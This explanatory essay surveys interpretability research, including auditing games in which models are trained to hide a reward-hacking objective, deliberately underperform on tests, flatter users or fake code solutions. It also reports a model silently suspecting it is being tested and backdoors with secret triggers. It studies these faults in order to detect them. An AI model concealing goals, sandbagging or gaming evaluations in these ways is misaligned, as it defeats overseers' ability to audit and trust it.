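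Suppose a controller is trying to raise the formality of a model's writing to 1 on some scale. The observer's first estimate is 0, but the true value is 0.2, so the reported error is 1 and m is 0.2. If each correction halves the reported error, the estimate reaches 0.999 after ten steps. The true formality is then about 1.2, which is 0.2 above the target. More corrections would not help, because the controller responds only to the reported error, which is now almost zero. If formality also responds 10 per cent more strongly than the observer predicts, the final error is about 0.3.

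Feedback can compensate for a lot of missing knowledge about a system, but not for biased measurements. Cruise control can hold a car's speed on a hill without any information about the hill, but if the speedometer reads 5 kilometres an hour too low, the car will go 5 kilometres an hour too fast.

The formula is exact only if effects are linear, which they are not in a transformer. To test it, Erramilli trained twelve small transformers on a task with a known answer and steered them in this way. The formula's predictions correlated closely with the actual final errors (0.952) and had the right sign in 96 per cent of cases. In versions of the task where the answer depended on two inputs jointly as well as separately, including the joint effect in the observer and steering direction reduced the tracking error by 29 per cent. When there was no joint effect, the extra detail brought no reliable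 benefit.

### A better prediction without a better choice

In other tasks, the controller makes only one choice. Erramilli used sentences like the one about Anna, Ben and the milk, and 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had linked to choosing the right name. The controller had to pick a single set of heads to disable for every sentence, so that the model's preference for the right name would fall by a target amount, such as one unit. Nobody needs to do this in practice, but the results are easy to measure.

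The simplest observer assumed that the effects of disabling several heads add up. A more detailed one allowed for interactions between groups of heads, which matter because some heads take over when others are disabled. Both learned from the measured effects of disabling 160 sets of heads and then predicted the average effects of 320 new sets. The detailed observer's typical error was 0.395, compared with 0.486 for the simple one. But the sets it chose were hardly better, with an average loss of 1.015 compared with 1.016.

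The average effect leaves out how much the effect varies from one sentence to another. Suppose the target is a fall of one unit. Disabling one set of heads lowers the preference by exactly one unit in every sentence, while disabling another lowers it by two units in half the sentences and not at all in the rest. Both have an average effect of one, but the first set always hits the target and the second always misses by one. For any set,

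loss = |average effect − target| + extra loss from variation

The detailed observer chose sets whose average effects were closer to the target, but the effects of those sets also varied more, and the two differences almost cancelled out. Even a controller given every set's exact average effect would have picked the best set in only 3 of 30 cases.

Erramilli then changed what the observer learned to predict. In the main test, two observers used the same measurements and allowed for the same interactions between pairs of heads, but one predicted each set's average effect and the other predicted its loss directly. Predicting loss directly reduced the actual loss by 18.5 per cent, from 1.093 to 0.891. The chosen sets' averages were farther from the target (0.397 instead of 0.286), but the extra loss from variation fell from 0.807 to 0.494.

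Steering was sometimes worse than leaving the model alone. With a target of one unit, doing nothing gives a loss of exactly 1, and the observer trained on loss achieved a loss 10.9 per cent lower. With a target of half a unit, its loss was 46 per cent higher than doing nothing. Erramilli chose the one-unit target for the main test after a pilot suggested that it would work, so the 18.5 per cent figure may be a favourable example.

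The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, on a task of continuing a repeated sequence. Allowing for interactions between pairs of heads cut the error in predicting average effects from 0.121 to 0.040. With those interactions included, training on loss instead of the average effect reduced the loss of the chosen actions by 8.9 per cent, from 0.955 to 0.870. This advantage disappeared at the largest of three targets. Erramilli used only prompts on which the model already clearly preferred the right answer to two alternatives.

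These gains are modest and come from narrow tasks, but they are direct evidence on whether more detail improves the choice of action. In an earlier GPT-2 run, adding interactions between pairs of heads to an observer already trained on loss reduced the loss by only about 3 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Training the observer on the right quantity helped much more than describing the heads in more detail. Researchers applied a similar principle to unlearning when they chose weights by the predicted damage and benefit of the actual edit.

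### Tasks for which a simple method already exists

Researchers can score these methods only when they know what a good result looks like, and people who know that can often use a simple method. For example, a user can prompt a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Smith and colleagues had thousands of prompts labelled as harmful or harmless, the kind of data needed to train a linear probe. AxBench also did not test what happens when a user tries to override the prompt, a known weakness of prompting.

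Interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied to the DeepMind results by arguing that such tests do not fairly measure the value of understanding a model. Marks thinks that value lies mostly in cases where no available data isolates the behaviour of interest. For example, one model may give the answer it calculates to be true, and another the answer it predicts people will believe. If people's beliefs are correct throughout the training data, both models give the same answers. No probe trained on those answers can then tell the models apart, but someone who could recognise the two calculations inside them might be able to.

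Marks and colleagues had tried something similar with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the internal features that a person judged to be about gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Somebody later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks agrees that this makes the demonstration less impressive but doesn't accept that it undermines the argument. Another reader doubted that the situation would often arise, because people able to study a model's internals could spend the same effort creating those examples.

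A model's own categories may also differ from people's. An SAE feature might represent something close to harmful intent but not identical to it. A probe trained on people's labels would then score higher, even if the feature predicted the model's behaviour better. One reader suggested testing how well each method predicts behaviour instead, for example by predicting a refusal when the model has read only part of the prompt. Researchers could also train a linear probe on refusals, so the simple method might still do better.

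## Whether looking inside a model finds hidden faults or gives false assurance

Marks's argument applies most directly to unnoticed faults, since nobody can tune a simple method to find them. If a detailed view of a model's internals is ever worth the effort, it should be for finding these faults. The critics' warning about false confidence also matters most here, because a company that wrongly concludes a model has no serious faults may release it to millions of people.

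A search for unknown faults is hard to score because nobody has a list of the faults in an ordinary model. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and test whether people or AI agents who haven't been told what it is can find it. They call this an auditing game.

### Planted faults

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then trained it not to reveal that objective when questioned. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. Four teams and one model are too few to measure how much any one tool helps, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Also in 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran another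 auditing exercise, using models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors could not identify these models from their answers alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to act as a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some faked solutions to impossible programming problems. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Each version then received either weaker or stronger training not to confess.

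The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

The three best tools all worked from outside the model, each using a varied set of inputs written by a second language model. Success rose to 58.0 per cent when the audited model continued plain text, without the format that casts it as an assistant. It was 53.2 per cent when the model wrote the user's next message, and 51.6 per cent when it continued an answer whose opening words were already fixed. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques were no better than chat.

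Five tools used the models' internals. They were a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, a method that reads off the word a middle layer would predict, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their value depended on how the fault had got into the model:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training not to confess | Internal tools compared with chat alone |
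|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost no change, at about 34 per cent |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

No tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on the models in the last row. Nobody knows which row is most like the faults that arise in ordinary training, so a developer can't assume that the encouraging results in the first row apply.

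### Evidence the auditor could not use

A tool could produce good evidence and still not help the agent. The autoencoder did help with one model, which had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned a particular law. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Features about governance and regulation led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers showed the bias. Two of the outside tools found it in 15 of 16 audits.

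On a model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder also gave a relevant clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for faked solutions. Steering models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed up these false confessions.

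Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence. Haiku's failures are still informative because they resemble those of the people who studied a diagram of a simulated business without running it any better. A clue about programming formats helps only if the auditor can work out what to test next.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a different limit in audits of 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often an auditing agent with 15 turns found it without tools for examining the model's internals (a correlation of 0.79). The pattern was similar when the agent had those tools. This is discouraging because audits are most needed for models that never mention their faults.

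Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, did better. The technique uses one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary words, then tries to rebuild the activations from the description to check how much information it contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents with this tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. According to the website Noqta, the agents identified the hidden motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent for the baselines. They therefore still missed it in at least 85 per cent of audits.

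Anthropic also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6, a model with no planted fault. Noqta reports signs that the model suspected it was being tested, but didn't say so, in about 16 per cent of tasks involving destructive code and 26 per cent of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. If these signs were false and random, they should have appeared about equally often in all three settings. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only moderate evidence that the suspicions were real, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that independent methods agreed with their findings.

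### Faults that nobody planted

Testing on planted faults may make tools for looking inside a model seem better than they are. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked for odd behaviour that nobody had intended. An AI agent read models' answers to tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, picked out surprising answers, and edited the prompts to find the cause.

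In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma's output gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs a and b. It had evidently relied on the names "max" and "min" rather than the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues then showed other agents a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the agents' predictions. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool. All four researchers had helped develop at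 least one of the tools, so they are unlikely to be biased against the tools.

The likely reason is that narrow training leaves an obvious trace. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, its activations may represent that word even when nobody has mentioned it, and an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. Gemma's mistake came from two names that were already in the prompt, so nothing seemed out of place. The tools usually revealed both the cause and the behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues found only 0.6 per cent of the real causal links stated outright in the natural language autoencoder outputs they checked. The agents had to guess which of the many things the model was representing had caused the behaviour.

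The best achievable score on the test is unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt. The agents were allowed to read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment. Anyone with access to Gemma can rename the inputs and run the edited prompt, so the task is only a proxy for cases where no such edit exists, such as finding out whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected an answer. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the easier task is a bad sign for those cases.

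Some researchers reply that internal tools are for suggesting explanations, not for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone, which weakens the claim that the tool was necessary. But people had already noticed these behaviours, and guessing from a description can't help with a fault that has never appeared in the model's behaviour.

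### A neuron with three meanings

A tool's output can also be clear, consistent and wrong. People often interpret a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT, an early Google language model, using several collections of text. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 had a different theme in each collection. On the website Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

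Anyone who had used only one collection of sentences would have had a convincing label for the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns for each neuron they examined. They also tried random mixtures of neurons, which they had no reason to expect would mean anything. Two annotators agreed that 82 per cent of the resulting sets of sentences had a pattern, compared with 80 per cent for real neurons and 14 per cent for sentences picked at random.

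This happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region. It is like trying to learn what "north" means by interviewing the ten northernmost residents of a city. They are neighbours, so they probably have something in common. They may all be students in one city and port workers in another, but neither fact explains what north means. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections of text. They did find some patterns that held across a whole collection, not only among close neighbours.

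### An intervention that opens its own route

Changing a pattern of activity is a more direct test than reading examples, but the change may itself create the predicted effect, as it did with the trained edits to random attention heads. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out one way this can happen. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three activations, then combines these into an output y:

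h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The output always equals the input, and h₃ carries that value to the output. An input of 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and correctly changes the output to 5.

Now suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores its input along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂, and copies only the activity along v. The two runs differ by 4/√2 in that direction, so the researcher adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is

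0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The result matches the researcher's prediction, but the explanation is wrong. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is zero in every ordinary run, so the runs differ only in h₁. Because v combines the two activations, the copying puts half of that difference into h₂, which does affect the output, through a pathway the network never uses in ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues found what they consider the same effect in GPT-2 small, which they tested on choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Earlier research had found that one MLP layer contributed almost nothing to this task. But an automatic search found a direction in that layer along which copying activity from another sentence reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent. Copying the whole layer's activity slightly strengthened the preference. Researchers should be suspicious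 when copying part of a layer's activity has a large effect but copying all of it does not.

Makelov and colleagues also removed the component of the direction that later parts of the model ignore. The effect fell from 47 to 14 per cent, which suggests that most of it depended on a normally dormant route. They ran the same check on a direction in the model's running totals, where earlier work suggested the information should be, and its effect fell only from 141 to 128 per cent. (Above 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.) They think dormant routes also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not found them.

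In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion". Real activations vary in ways that later parts of a network ignore, so a correct direction may include some of that variation. They calculated that even h₃, the correct answer in the small network, fails the check, because removing its ignored component changes the output from 5 to 1.8.

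That figure depends on how the researcher does the copying. Makelov and colleagues define copying for directions of length 1, but the shortened direction has a length below 1. Rescaling it to length 1 makes h₃ give 5 again, but the false direction v then gives 5 too. This network's output depends on a single combination of the three activations, so the example can show that a wrong account may pass a test, but not whether the check would catch it.

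The evidence from GPT-2 is more relevant, but the two groups disagree about that too. Copying along the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share such a signal, so one that shifts 47 per cent of the preference matters. Whichever group is right, a researcher who reported only the 47 per cent would have given a false impression of how the model normally chooses a name.

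### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

More than one explanation of a network may score perfectly on every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is.

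The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on its own. They could read the neurons in each circuit as simple logical steps in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, which gave about 45,500 explanations in total. Starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network did not produce a single explanation either, because two different algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, in 159 places in total.

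When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. These networks are tiny, and nobody can count every circuit in a language model. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

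Méloux and colleagues accept that having several explanations for the same network may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control what it does. It matters more to someone looking for faults, because two explanations can predict all the same outputs but differ on which neuron to disable or what will happen after a part is damaged. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this, because many are about equally simple.

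Researchers can now catch some of these errors by repeating an analysis on other data, comparing the effect of a part with the effect of the whole component, and changing the parts that an explanation leaves out. In Méloux's later comparison of more than thirty measures, that last step was necessary for telling good explanations from bad ones. Researchers also often find a substantially different circuit when they replace their examples with others of the same meaning. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will remain stable under such changes. This matters because an unstable circuit is a poor basis for action, but a stable circuit can still be wrong. For example, neuron 221 would probably still have looked like a detector of questions about songs if some of the Quora questions had been swapped for similar ones.

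### What a clean result is worth

Barez and colleagues think false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. In one of their examples, researchers examine 30 per cent of a model's computation and announce that they have found no circuit for deception. In another, a team studies the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But a feature with a harmless label could still contribute to deception, and the team would have missed it.

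The size of this problem is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious fault before anyone examines it, and d the chance that an audit finds such a fault if it exists. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result

P(fault | nothing found) = p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10 per cent and the fault is equally likely to be anywhere in the model's computation. If researchers examine 30 per cent of the computation and would recognise the fault on seeing it, d is 0.3. A clean result then lowers the chance of a fault only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. If d were 0.9, it would fall to about 1 per cent.

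The same formula applies to tests of a model's behaviour, which also miss faults. In both cases, d is the hardest number to obtain. Auditing games provide estimates, but only for planted faults, which seem easier to find by looking inside the model than natural ones. A team that overestimates d will be too confident even if everything it has reported about the model is true.

Barez and colleagues add that many researchers analyse a substitute for the model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, can rebuild a model's activations accurately without performing the same computation, so the absence of a dangerous mechanism in the autoencoder does not show that the model lacks one. They want researchers to state how much they examined and with what tools. A team should say, for instance, that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 per cent of scores for influence on the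 output, rather than that the model has none. This wording is more honest, but a developer still can't infer from it how likely the remaining 90 per cent is to contain a fault.

Careful explanations of complete networks can need revision too. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating any mechanistic finding as "the best explanation supported by current evidence".

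In their survey, Barez and colleagues tried to answer whether understanding how models work makes them safer, but left the question open. They expect internal analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. They cite models that behave well until they see a secret trigger. Standard tests did not reveal this flaw, but in 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues detected it from the models' activations. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that better training might eventually make internal analysis less necessary. For now, they want it to be one of several safeguards and don't think it can guarantee safety by itself.

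The uncertainty about d matters much less once a team has found something. If an autoencoder suggests that a model is biased against regulation, an auditor can check by asking the model about twenty laws. Such leads are useful even if nine out of ten are false, provided that they are easy to check. The check should use ordinary inputs where possible, because an intervention on the model's internals may create the effect it seems to confirm. Some leads are harder to check. Researchers can't simply ask a model whether it internally represents a situation as a possible test, so they have to compare several imperfect methods, as Anthropic did with the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

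Combining methods helps most when they miss different faults. If two audits each find half of all faults and their failures are unrelated, two clean results lower a 10 per cent chance of a fault to about 3 per cent. If both miss the same faults, the second audit adds nothing, and the chance stays at about 5 per cent, where it was after the first. In AuditBench, giving the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program, raised its successes on models that agreed with users' mistakes from 17 of 64 audits to 41. On models that withheld information to protect animals, the transcripts lowered its successes from 60 to 37.
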